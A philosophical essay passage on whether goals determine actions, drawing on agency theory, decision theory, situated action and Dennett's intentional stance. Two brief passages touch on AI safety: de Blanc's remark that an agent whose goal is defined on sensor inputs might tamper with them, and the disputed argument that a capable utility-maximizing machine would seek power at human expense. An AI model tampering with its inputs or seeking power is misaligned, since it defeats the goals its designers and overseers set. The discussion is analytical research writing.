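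Steward concedes that her appeal to settling something *at a time* doesn't exclude this reading, and that she was too quick to assume that compatibilists, who think determinism leaves room for free action, will rely on the causal theory. She rests her case instead on the claim that our concept of an agent is incompatible with determinism. She suggests, citing developmental psychology among other evidence, that children come to think of an agent as something that can move its body, has a point of view, has simple mental states such as wanting, and settles some of its own movements, so that these are not the inevitable result of what went before. She calls this an empirical claim and acknowledges that she has no conclusive argument for it.

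Even if Steward is right about our concept of agency, the concept may contain a mistake. Eagle compares it with the concept of a well-adapted animal, which involved a designer before the theory of evolution. Biologists gave up the designer, and people went on correctly describing animals as well adapted. Eagle thinks that if physicists found deterministic laws governing every constituent of our bodies, we would go on calling ourselves agents. This reply is hard for Steward to answer because it accepts her account of how we think about agents. She would have to show that openness is more essential to agency than a designer was to adaptation.

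Clancy (2013), in *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling*, tries to give the compatibilist a notion of settling that does not depend on the causal theory. On his account, a question is unsettled if its answer would have been different had some agent's mental states been different. In his example, Rufus has a reason to take the bus, because he wants to save money on petrol, and a reason not to, because he wants to avoid other passengers. His attitudes and inner conditions determine that he will board. But he would not have boarded if his mental states had been different, so Clancy counts the question of whether he will board as unsettled.

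Steward (2013), in *Responses*, points out that it may be unsettled whether a radioactive atom will emit a particle, even though this depends on nobody's mind. She offers Clancy a better definition of settling. An agent settles a question at a time if the answer depends on her mental states at that time, does not depend on anyone's mental states afterwards, and is fixed from then on. By this test, the courier settles whether she takes the bridge, even if determinism is true. She settles it at the last moment when a change of mind could have kept her off the bridge.

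Steward still doesn't accept this as an account of agency. Clancy says that "Rufus-the-agent", a part of Rufus distinct from his attitudes, produces the action. Steward can't see what is left for this part to do if Rufus's attitudes and other properties already ensure that he boards. This is a good objection to dividing Rufus in two. A compatibilist could avoid it by saying that Rufus acts when his attitudes lead him onto the bus in the normal way, but this would bring back the causal theory and the problem of the climber. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also thinks that Steward needs a stronger case. In her reply, Steward says that Beebee questions the assumption that earlier conditions sufficient for an event must include all its causes. Without that assumption, Rufus might help to cause something that was going to happen anyway.

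### Whether an open act is a matter of luck

Two couriers could have identical wants, beliefs and brains until they reach the fork, where one turns onto the bridge and the other doesn't. Nothing in their histories explains the difference, so it looks like chance, and chance seems to give a person no more control over her actions than determinism would.

The philosopher Alfred Mele makes an argument of this kind. A review in Philosophy Now answers with the case of a man who is deciding whether to move in, finds many reasons for it and none against, and decides to do it. It is hard to see any luck in that decision. On Steward's view, as Buckareff explains it, an agent needs only the power to refrain from what he does. The man could have refrained from making that decision just then, but he need not have been able, given those reasons, to decide against moving in.

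This answer works well for easy choices. The courier at 0.7 might have paused before turning, and if chance determined how long she paused, that would hardly threaten her control. The answer helps less when she is at 0.6, or with the vet's two jobs, where the agent could take either option and nothing before the choice explains which one she takes. Steward can say that the agent explains it, but a critic will ask what this adds to the fact that she took one option and not the other.

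Cohen accepts Steward's argument against determinism but thinks that settling requires a conscious intention, and that this gives a better answer to the problem of luck. Steward thinks a person settles an idle foot movement if she could consciously have stopped it. Cohen imagines someone absorbed in an exam, with a chip in her brain that jiggles her foot when a man called Black presses a button. The chip would do nothing if she intended to keep still, but she isn't thinking about her foot. By Steward's test she settles that her foot jiggles, although it seems to be Black's doing. On Cohen's view, unlike Steward's, the agent doesn't settle absent-minded scratching, and what a person has in mind matters more to settling than Steward allows.

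### Open from the agent's own point of view

A choice may also be open in a weaker sense that doesn't depend on the laws of nature. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think that someone deliberating should not assign probabilities to her own options. Her choice is then open from her own point of view, even if an observer could predict it.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own choices have no role in her decision. The courier compares 25 expected minutes by the bridge with 30 by the road, and the comparison doesn't include the chance that she will pick the bridge. When people say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter", Spohn takes them to mean that a situation in which shorts would be the best choice is unlikely to arise. The remark is out of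 place once the speaker is deciding whether to put them on.

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) supports the same conclusion with a bet. Suppose the courier can buy a ticket that pays her the equivalent of 10 minutes if she takes the bridge. The table shows the expected utility, in minutes, of each thing she might do.

| Price of ticket | Bridge, with ticket | Bridge, no ticket | Road, with ticket | Road, no ticket |
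|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −24 | −25 | −39 | −30 |
| 11 | −26 | −25 | −41 | −30 |

At any price below 10, she does best to buy the ticket and take the bridge. Decision theorists often measure a person's probability for an event by the price she would pay for a bet on it. By this measure, someone who will pay anything up to 10 for a ticket worth 10 is certain of winning, so the courier is certain that she will take the bridge. But if she is certain of that, the bridge is the only option left for her, and the rule "choose the best option" would never exclude anything. Levi concludes that she should not have probabilities of this kind while she deliberates. He allows that she could assign numbers to her options without contradicting herself, as long as she doesn't use them to calculate expected utilities, but he thinks they would be useless.

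Spohn adds that the odds of such a bet are irrelevant to her. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 if she takes the road gains her 6, and so does one that costs 94 and pays 100. Either gain outweighs the five minutes she would lose, so she should buy either ticket and take the road, even though the odds are very different. We can learn from her willingness to buy what it would take to change her mind, but not how likely she thought she was to take the road.

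The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objects that we should consider the bet by itself. If the courier has any doubt that she will take the bridge, she may be wary of paying 9 for the ticket. Levi answers that while she is choosing, she can both buy the ticket and take the bridge, so that doubt does not arise. If she can only wait to see which way she goes, she may bet like anyone else, but she is no longer deliberating. Ulysses can still predict that the Sirens will hold him on their island, because the choice to stay comes later and he is now deciding whether to have his crew tie him up.

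Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, raises the main objection. The courier is uncertain what she will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. She can assign a probability to taking the bridge before and after she deliberates, so it would be odd if she couldn't do so while deliberating. It would be odder still if the dispatcher could assign one then and she couldn't, since she knows her own mind better.

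The gap also affects other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. His wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, so if he can't assign a probability to going there, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Spohn had already accepted this consequence, which also affects Newcomb's puzzle of the two boxes. Suppose you think there is a 0.6 chance that the predictor foresaw you taking only the closed box. If she is right 99 times in 100 whichever you choose, your own chance of taking only that box must be (0.6 − 0.01) ÷ (0.99 − 0.01), or about 0.602. So if you can't assign a probability to your choice, you can't assign one to her prediction either, and Levi infers that the puzzle is not a proper decision problem. Losing the probabilities of all these other events is a lot to accept for a principle that rests on the claim that probabilities for one's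 own acts are useless.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a more modest version. They note that gaps are common whenever people revise their beliefs. If a detective was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence, it would be misleading to report her as 75% sure. The deliberator's gap is special, they argue, because from her own point of view the question "What am I going to do?" turns into "What *should* I do?", and she answers it by looking at the bridge and the road rather than at evidence about herself. A landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast today, and then whether he expects to order it today, has in effect asked the same question twice. Liu and Price allow that the courier may remember an earlier probability or carry a phone that predicts her choice, and they think much of the dispute is about what to call a probability.

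Their version avoids most of Hájek's objections because it only rules out using evidence about oneself as a substitute for deciding. Learning that she takes the bridge on 95 days in 100 would give the courier no reason to take it today, unless she thought her past self had known something relevant. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Vavova likewise thinks that Hájek defeats some bad arguments but misses the most plausible form of the view, and that a puzzle remains.

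Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, contrasts an observer's view of the courier's action with her own, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the observer's diagram, arrows run from her beliefs and desires to her action. Deleting the arrows that lead into the action gives the diagram she uses in deliberating. Her action has no cause in her own diagram but may have sufficient causes in the observer's, so this openness is compatible with determinism.

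Whether an observer could always predict the agent is a separate question. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers the claim that if an agent is free to choose, even someone with full information about her and her situation could not always predict her choice, although she doesn't choose at random. For example, even in a deterministic world, the dispatcher will be wrong every time if he has to tell his prediction to a courier who always does the opposite, though he may be right every time if he keeps it to himself.

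### With and without determinism

The answer for each of the four senses of "determine" can depend on whether determinism is true. The right-hand column is for the case where determinism is false in the way Steward claims, so that actions themselves are open. Determinism could be false without actions being open, since chance might affect only things like radioactive atoms and never what anyone does.

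| A goal can... | If determinism is true | If actions are open |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an act | Only together with enough other facts, many of which may not concern goals or beliefs at all | No, because no set of earlier facts leaves only one possible act |
| Cause an act | Yes, and it may be part of a sufficient cause | Yes, as an influence that is not sufficient |
| Allow prediction | Yes, as far as the observer's knowledge and calculation reach | Yes, but at best with a high probability |
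| Describe an act afterwards | Yes | Yes |

If determinism is true and Steward is right about agency, there are no actions for goals to determine. Eagle's comparison with adaptation is a good reason to doubt that we would ever draw that conclusion.

In both columns, whatever the laws of nature are, the courier's goal and her belief at 0.7 leave the bridge as her only option if she follows the rule of highest expected utility. Steward claims that until the courier acts, it remains open whether she will follow the rule. The dispatcher can't tell from his records whether Steward is right. If the courier has taken the bridge on 99 of the 100 mornings when she was 70% confident, the exception may have had a cause he missed, or she may simply have been able to go either way. In both cases he should expect her to take the bridge tomorrow.

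## The view that action is worked out in the situation

The idea that an action takes shape only as the agent carries it out doesn't depend on any position on determinism. In the 1980s, some social scientists and computer scientists developed this idea into a theory of "situated action". They held that what a person does depends on the situation she finds and how she interprets it, and is not contained in any plan she made beforehand.

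Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, opens with two navigators described by the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the course first and then responds. The navigator from Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific, sets off towards an island without a course and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to the island at any moment, but he can't describe his route. Suchman, an anthropologist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argues that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, even when the agent has a plan.

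The Trukese navigator does have a goal. Someone who knew which island he wanted to reach could predict where he would land, though not how he would steer on the way. So the comparison counts much more clearly against the view that plans determine action than against the view that goals do.

The decision theorist's reply that news changes only the courier's beliefs assumes that the courier has assigned a probability to the news and a value to whatever may follow. Suchman doubts that anyone could do this for all the circumstances that might matter, and this doubt makes her case a stronger challenge to the idea that goals determine action. She quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who lists what a person must know to buy bread, including which bakers are open, how the streets run, how customers talk to shopkeepers and how to pay. Suchman says that writers always give part of such a list as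 though they could finish it with enough time and space.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked his students to write down what two people had said in a short conversation and, beside it, what the two had understood. The more exactness he demanded, the more laborious the task became, until the students gave up and told him it was impossible. Suchman's explanation is that everything they wrote down introduced more that needed explaining. If circumstances can't be fully listed either, nobody can prepare a response to each one, and people have to work out on the spot which ones matter.

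The courier may still have a policy that nobody has listed, including a disposition to turn back if she meets cows on the approach to the bridge. But we then have to explain where that disposition comes from, since another courier who is equally eager to arrive soon might wait instead.

### Two people and a photocopier

Suchman examined the opposing view by studying a machine whose design was based on it, a large photocopier with a computer attached, which its designers called an "expert help system". A user first answered questions about her originals and the copies she wanted. The program treated her answers as a statement of her goal, selected a plan for reaching it, and displayed the plan on a screen a little at a time. Sensors registered some of what she did, such as closing a cover, and the program responded with the next display. To choose a display, the program started from the last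 step of the plan and worked back through the conditions for each step until it found one that did not hold. It then displayed the instruction for meeting that condition.

Suchman videotaped people using the machine for the first time. Some worked in pairs, and because they had to explain to each other what they were doing, the tapes captured much of their reasoning. She then laid out the sessions in four columns: what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, what it displayed, and the designers' reason for the display.

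One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound document. The machine could make these only from loose sheets, so they first had to copy the pages one by one, using a part labelled "Bound Document Aid". They opened it, laid the document on the glass and read the next instruction, which was to slide the document cover to the left until it latched. They hadn't noticed the document cover, a smaller part inside, so they closed the whole Bound Document Aid instead.

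The sensors registered that the Bound Document Aid was shut. Because it has to be open for bound documents, the program displayed the instruction for opening it. The pair took the new display as a sign that they had done the last step correctly, as people usually do when an instructor moves on. One of them had doubts, since she hadn't slid anything to the left. "I just banged it down," she said. They opened the Bound Document Aid again and came back to the instruction they had misread. They got out of the loop only when one of them noticed the real cover while repeating the steps. A user in another pair, stuck in the same loop, decided that the document must be in the wrong place on the glass, wrongly assuming that the machine could detect its position.

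A human instructor would probably have reworded the instruction. The program could not distinguish someone who had not yet started from someone who had just made a mistake, because the machine was in the same state in both cases.

Suchman concludes that plans are resources for action and do not determine its course. People use them beforehand to think about what to do, and afterwards to explain what they did. Instructions also leave the course of action open, like a shopping list that specifies what to bring home but not which aisles to go down or how to choose between brands.

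The tapes support this conclusion well. The pair had the plan in front of them and were trying to follow it, but they had to work out which object "document cover" referred to. The tapes are much weaker evidence against the view that goals determine action. The pair wanted the same copies throughout, which explains why they reread the instructions and tried again instead of giving up. A follower of Davidson could add that they lacked a belief about which part was the document cover. Suchman also deliberately chose beginners, because their troubles reveal work that is hidden when a proficient user does it. We therefore can't infer from the tapes how much of ordinary life involves this kind of puzzling.

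In one passage she does extend her claim to goals. She says that people often don't know in advance what they want to bring about, and that they decide they were after something "all along" only once they come across it and like it. This may be true of the nurse and her walk in Northumberland, but not of two people who told a machine at the start that they wanted two-sided copies.

### Plans as programs and plans as directions

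Agre and Chapman developed a similar idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *What are plans for?* (1988). They contrast two views of how an agent uses a plan. The first treats a plan as a program, whose steps a simple mechanism carries out without judgement. The second treats it as a communication, which the agent uses as she would use directions from a friend, working out what it means in her situation.

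Agre gave three people who didn't know the area directions for the three blocks from his flat in Boston to the subway. He told them to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. All three got there, although the directions didn't mention that Essex Street had no sign anywhere near the junction, that a fence would force them into a short detour to the right, or that a parking lot before the turning did not count as "the first right". Agre could leave them to work these things out because they would be able to see the street for themselves.

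Agre and Chapman give four reasons for doubting that plans work like programs.

- Constructing such a plan takes too much computation. Chapman had proved results to this effect, and the difficulty grows quickly as the descriptions of actions become more realistic.
- The world changes while the agent is acting. Someone going to the kitchen for a pen may find the door closed, or may see a pen on a desk just outside. A program can include a test for the door, but almost anything might turn out to be an opportunity.
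- A mechanism without judgement needs every detail spelled out, and real activity has too many details.
- A program may contain the step "put block A on block B", but something has to determine which block is A. This can be hard work, as anyone knows who has looked for a suitcase at an airport.

The pair at the photocopier had the last of these problems with "document cover".

Agre and Chapman wrote a program called Pengi to show what an agent can do without a plan. Pengi plays the video game Pengo, in which the player moves a penguin around a board of ice cubes while bees hunt it. If the penguin kicks a cube, the cube slides in a straight line and kills any bee it hits. If no cube is in line with a bee, the penguin can kick one from the left so that it stops against another cube, directly above or below the bee. The penguin can then walk around the cube it kicked and kick it at the bee.

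A planning program would work out these four steps in advance and keep checking that nothing had spoiled them. Pengi had no list of steps; at each moment it looked for certain arrangements on the board and made the move that suited what it found. It made the final kick because a cube next to the penguin was in line with a bee, and would have made the same kick if the cube had been there by luck. Instead of keeping track of each bee individually, Pengi registered "the-bee-I-am-chasing", which could be one bee now and another a minute later. According to Agre and Chapman, the unfinished program played "a pretty decent game". It dropped one manoeuvre when something got in the way and took up another when a chance arose, but it also did silly things in situations they had not yet provided for.

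Pengi shows that behaviour can serve a goal over several steps without a plan. It doesn't show that goals are unnecessary, because its makers chose arrangements and moves that would kill bees and keep the penguin alive, and they describe Pengi's activity as directed at those goals. They also accept that many activities require plans, and that Pengi might need one if the game were harder.

### A dispute about symbols

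Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended traditional cognitive science against the claim that theories based on symbols cannot account for how people deal with a changing world. They define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns. A symbol system turns sensory input into symbols, stores some of them, and produces other symbols that cause movements. For example, without any plan, the sight of a cat may produce a symbol for the cat, which triggers a symbol for petting it, which makes the hand move. In a longer activity, the system can alternate between perceiving, thinking and moving, with or without a long-term strategy.

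On this account, the courier could have the rule "if I am in a hurry and lorries are queuing, turn off". The rule includes a goal, depends on what she sees and requires no plan for the journey. Vera and Simon claim that the best-known programs in the situated-action tradition are thoroughly symbolic. Pengi's "the-bee-I-am-chasing" seems to fit their definition of a symbol, because it stands for a bee and affects what the program does next. They also complain that critics misrepresent them. Simon's theory of bounded rationality, on which people reason with limited knowledge and time, does not assume a fixed list of options, and existing symbolic programs could revise their descriptions of a problem while working on it.

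Suchman (1993), in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, answered Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. Her thesis already contained the basis for an answer. In it, she accused cognitive scientists of substituting a description of the situation for the situation itself. She wanted to know how people connect the two, as the pair did when they found the cover. Someone could still ask this while accepting that symbols in the pair's brains produced every movement they made. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, a further response, does not accept that claim about symbols. He thinks it is a mistake to treat processes in the brain as the same kind of thing as the symbols that people write and read. According to *Situated cognition*, Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an important reading of them, and the whole debate depends on old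 puzzles in philosophy and psychology.

Vera and Simon established that a quick, unplanned response to one's surroundings is compatible with symbols and goals. Whether the brain actually works by means of symbols remained in dispute. Much of the remaining disagreement arose because Vera and Simon were asking what kind of mechanism could produce intelligent behaviour, while Suchman was asking how people make sense of their own and each other's actions in particular circumstances. Neither answer implies that a goal is enough to determine an action. If a rule triggers the courier's turn, what she does depends on which rules she has acquired as well as on what she wants.

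### What gets considered

Even an agent with an exact utility function may not be able to use it to choose an action in time. One reason is the frame problem, which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969 when they wanted a program to reason in formal logic about the effects of actions. A statement that moving a block changes where the block is is easy to write. But the program must also conclude that the block keeps its colour and that the door stays shut, and writing a separate statement for everything an action leaves unchanged soon becomes unmanageable. Logicians have found ways to deal with this technical problem. Philosophers have since used the name for the wider problem of how an agent can tell which consequences of an act are worth thinking about when it can't check them all.

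Suppose that 40 yes-or-no facts could affect how the courier's journey turns out. They can combine in more than a trillion ways, and if she could check a million combinations every second, she would need almost 13 days for each route. She could save time by ignoring the facts that don't matter, but she would have to consider each fact to find out whether it matters. She could ask whether considering the facts is worth the time, but asking that has consequences she would also have to consider, so at some point she has to stop without having calculated that she should.

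In practice, people never consider most possibilities. Suchman quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who dashes out of his office without consciously thinking that the floor continues on the other side of the door. If someone asked, he would say he believed it, but he didn't have to check. Which possibilities the courier considers depends on her habits, her training and whatever catches her eye. A colleague with the same utilities who grew up beside the river might look at the height of the water and turn back on a day when the courier rides on.

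Something other than the goal therefore selects what an agent considers on a given morning, but the goal may have influenced that selection over a longer period. The courier notices lorries and not the colour of the houses because lorries have made her late before. We could test this by changing what she wants. Suppose her employer starts rewarding undamaged parcels instead of speed, and she comes to care about keeping parcels intact rather than arriving quickly. If she begins to notice potholes after a few weeks, her goals guide her by shaping her habits of attention. If she still notices only lorries, the habit has persisted even though the goal that formed it has changed.

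### Small worlds

Leonard Savage's theorem ranks acts across every state of the world, but he knew that nobody could apply it to the world as a whole. He contrasted the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought it was ridiculous to take the first to its extreme, which would require someone to choose a single policy for the rest of her life, in every detail, before doing anything else. He proposed that people apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified pictures that ignore most of the differences between possible states.

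The courier has been using a small world in which the bridge is either open or closed and an open bridge means a 10-minute ride. She gives it a 0.7 chance of being open, so she takes it. If she remembers that workmen sometimes let traffic across in one direction at a time, which makes the ride 40 minutes, she divides her 0.7 into 0.5 for a clear bridge and 0.2 for one with workmen. The expected time is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 31 minutes, compared with 30 by the road, so she takes the road.

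Only the detail of her picture has changed, since she is still 70% confident that the bridge is open and her utility function and decision rule are the same. She would have made the same choice with the simpler picture as with the finer one if she had entered the average time for an open bridge, about 18.6 minutes, instead of 10. But she would have needed the finer picture, or long experience of the bridge, to work out that average. Savage thought that choosing a small world was a matter of judgement and experience, and he could give no complete set of rules for it.

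An approximation like this can still serve the goal. If workmen are on the bridge one day in a thousand, the simpler picture will almost always lead the courier to the faster route and save her the time she would have spent thinking.

### When the agent replaces its picture of the world

An agent that adds detail to its picture of the world can keep its utility function, since a ride with workmen is still a ride of so many minutes. A greater difficulty arises when the agent gives up the picture in which it defined its utilities. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an "ontological crisis", where an ontology is the agent's model of what its environment contains and how that environment behaves. He imagines an artificial agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region at a certain temperature, which its programmers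 have defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. Its utility function is still defined only for states in the old model, so it assigns no numbers to states in the new one.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, because the possible inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes. But they usually want the agent to change something in the world, and the agent might tamper with the inputs instead. De Blanc therefore tries to translate the old utility function into the agent's new model of the world.

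1. Describe each picture by a finite set of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another and the probability of each observation in each state. The available actions and observations must be the same in both pictures.
2. Look for a translation that gives, for every new state, the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. Look for a second translation that goes from the old states to the new ones.
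3. Test the two together. Start from a new state, translate it into the old picture, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new picture predicts directly. Run the same test starting from the old states, and check that the two pictures also lead the agent to expect similar observations.
4. Measure each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Add up the mismatches and keep adjusting both translations to make the total as small as possible.
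5. Give each new state the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in the translation.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that there are five squares. The table shows the best translation de Blanc's program found in ten runs, with the squares numbered from the left. The last column applies the same translation to a goal he does not discuss, standing on the third of the four squares.

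| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's own goal, the agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect. The fit between the old and new pictures is imperfect, however. A step right from the second of the five squares leads to the third, but a prediction made through the old picture gives the third square only a 28% chance and the fourth 72%.

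With the other goal, the agent walks to the fourth square. In the old corridor, square 3 was both third from the left and next to the right end. These are different squares in the new corridor, and the method favours the one next to the end, though nothing in the original goal supports that choice over the other. De Blanc's example has the same ambiguity, since the old right end was also the fourth square from the left. He allows that the agent might stop one square short of the new end, though he considers this a bit of a stretch.

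De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models, it takes too much computation for large ones, and his program produced different translations in different runs. The method also matches states by how they behave, while an agent may care about something else, and a faster computer would not fix that. Doctors faced a problem of this kind when ventilators made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. "Keeping the patient alive" had covered both heartbeat and brain function, and doctors could not find out which mattered by learning more about ventilators. De Blanc points out that people go through ontological crises too, and he suggests studying how they resolve them.

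The crisis therefore shows that once an agent's picture of the world has changed, its utility function alone does not determine what it does. The agent also needs a way to translate its values into the new picture, and two agents with the same original function could do this differently. But the old goal still limits the result, since no sensible translation would have sent de Blanc's agent to the left end of the corridor.

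### Three things the courier never considered

The courier has a utility function over minutes and a small world with two states. How much these guide her in an unforeseen event depends on the event.

Suppose she finds that the river has flooded both the bridge and the road. She can't use conditionalization to work out what to believe, because she had given this possibility no probability. But she can draw up a new small world that includes a ferry and a long detour through the hills, and estimate how long each would take. Her utility function covers any arrival time, so she can use it to compare them. The dispatcher didn't foresee the flood either, but can predict that she will look for another quick way across.

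If she comes upon an injured cyclist instead, her function does determine an action, which is to ride on, but she will probably stop. She never cared only about minutes, so stopping doesn't show that her goals have ceased to guide her. Her function was an approximation that worked on mornings when nobody was hurt. A defender of fixed utilities can say that her full utility function always included the welfare of strangers. This is probably right, since anyone who knew her could have predicted that she would stop.

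The customer's note asking the courier to come tomorrow is more like the corridor. The function assigns the highest value to the shortest ride, even if it takes her to a locked door. Until now, the same route had always got her to the address quickly and got the parcel to the customer when he wanted it, so she never had to ask which of the two she was after. If she cared about his convenience all along, the note only tells her how to serve it. But she may never have had a view about it, and then her wish to arrive soon doesn't settle whether to turn round or leave the parcel on the step.

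## The view that goals are an observer's description

It is not obvious what would settle whether the courier wanted the customer's convenience or only a quick ride. On Davidson's theory, the answer depends on which want caused her to ride. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people attribute goals as a way of predicting behaviour, and that they are justified in doing so when it helps them to predict.

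### The intentional stance

Suppose someone is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. She could in principle work it out from the machine's circuits and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, or from what each part of the program is meant to do, which he calls taking the design stance. Either would take her far too long, so she takes the *intentional stance* instead. She treats the computer as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, asks what it would be rational to do, and expects it to take the queen she has left undefended.

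Her prediction doesn't require anything in the computer that corresponds to a wish to win. She could reasonably expect a program to take the queen whether it searches through millions of positions or looks up its moves in an enormous table. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts Dennett's view with theories like Davidson's, on which reasons are causes. For Dennett, a reason is the best explanation of an action that the agent or anyone else could give. Two observers could therefore both be justified in attributing different goals to the same system, if each made successful predictions in their own context.

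Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that people tend to find the physical stance more helpful for planets and the intentional stance more helpful for animals. A thermostat is somewhere in between. If we say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder, we will correctly predict that it will turn on the heating. But "it closes a switch below 20 degrees" is just as short and gives the same prediction. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether thermostats are agents at all. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) leave that question open in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and ask what it means for a system to behave *as if* it were an agent.

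### A utility function for a twitching robot

If a goal is only a description, we need to know whether any behavior couldn't be described that way. We can make any single act look best by assigning it a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, has argued that the same method works for a whole policy. Grace (2021) describes his argument and replies to it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

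Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Its policy specifies a twitch for every possible history of the world up to that moment. Now define the robot's utility for doing action *a* after history *h* as follows:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy specifies *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets 1 at every step by twitching as it does. Over a hundred steps it gets 100, and any other behavior would get 99 at most, so the robot maximizes *U*. The construction doesn't depend on twitching, so we can use it to give a utility function to a rock, a courier or a chess program.

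The robot's policy may not maximize this function if its actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose twitching wears out the motor after three steps, but lying still at the second step would make it last for ten. The robot gets 3 by following its policy, but would get 9 by lying still once and then twitching as the policy specifies. We can repair the function by making it give 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy. The robot then gets only 1 in total if it lies still, so following the policy is best again.

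So saying only that a system maximizes a utility function doesn't rule out any behavior. Adding that the function is *U* doesn't help, because we need the policy to write *U* down, and with the policy we can already predict the twitches.

Shah was attacking the argument that a very intelligent machine will obey the axioms of rational preference, so it will maximize expected utility and therefore seek power at our expense. In the comments on Grace's essay, he grants that the argument works if we assume the machine cares about fairly simple things. But he thinks this is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the machine's intelligence or from the axioms.

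Requiring utility to depend only on how things stand at a given time, and not on how they got there, is too strict a way to block the construction. Under this restriction, the fruit trader who paid three coins to end up with the apple she started with would fail to maximize, provided that she prefers having more coins. But Grace describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He is back where he started with less money, yet the airline hasn't tricked him, because he wanted to spend some time in Paris.

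### What behaviour alone can show

McGregor and colleagues reach a similar result for an observer who must infer a system's beliefs as well as its goal. They imagine a theorist who knows how a robot would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist describes an environment the robot might believe it is in and an event that counts as success. The description fits if no other behaviour would make that event more likely to happen at least once.

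Every system fits some description of this kind, though it may be a trivial one. If the system's behaviour is deterministic, there is even a description that fits *only* this behaviour, in which the system believes that doing anything else would end all hope of success. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that no description singles out a random behaviour in this way. If the courier tosses a coin at 0.6, for example, always taking the bridge would serve any goal just as well, provided the coin toss serves that goal perfectly.

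This changes when the agent's abilities are limited. For example, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never does, she misses both. The best she can do is toss a coin at each exit, which gives her a 1 in 4 chance of getting it right. Her goal therefore singles out a random policy among those she can follow.

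The theorist also can't separate goals from beliefs. Suppose a stranded hiker has made a radio call and thinks there is a 90% chance it got through. A second call would get through only on channel A if the first one did, and only on channel B if it didn't. She needs only one call to get through, so she should use B. If she does, the theorist could explain her choice by saying either that she thinks her first call probably succeeded and wants at least one success, or that she is certain it failed and wants the next one to succeed.

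McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's view, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They doubt it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does, but they do not yet have a way to rank one description above another.

### When a goal is a better description than a list

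We can rank descriptions by how accurately and briefly they predict. Suppose we have to write a program that predicts the robot's twitches. One program could simply list them. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch and pick the one that scores highest on *U*. But *U* already contains the list, so the second program would be longer and no more accurate.

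For the courier, by contrast, the goal is the shorter description. A list of her choices on 200 mornings has 200 entries, while "she minimizes her expected travel time" takes one line and also predicts her choice the next morning. On this view, a system is goal-directed if treating it as pursuing a goal is the best way to predict it.

This is a good answer to the charge that talk of goals is empty, but it depends on what "best" means. If it means best for a particular person, the result depends on what she knows. Some people have no better way of predicting their laptop than to suppose that it has goals, but only because they don't know how it works. If "best" means the shortest program that predicts the system, the result depends on the programming language. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. That difference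 matters little for an animal with a long record of complicated behaviour, but it could change whether a thermostat counts as having goals.

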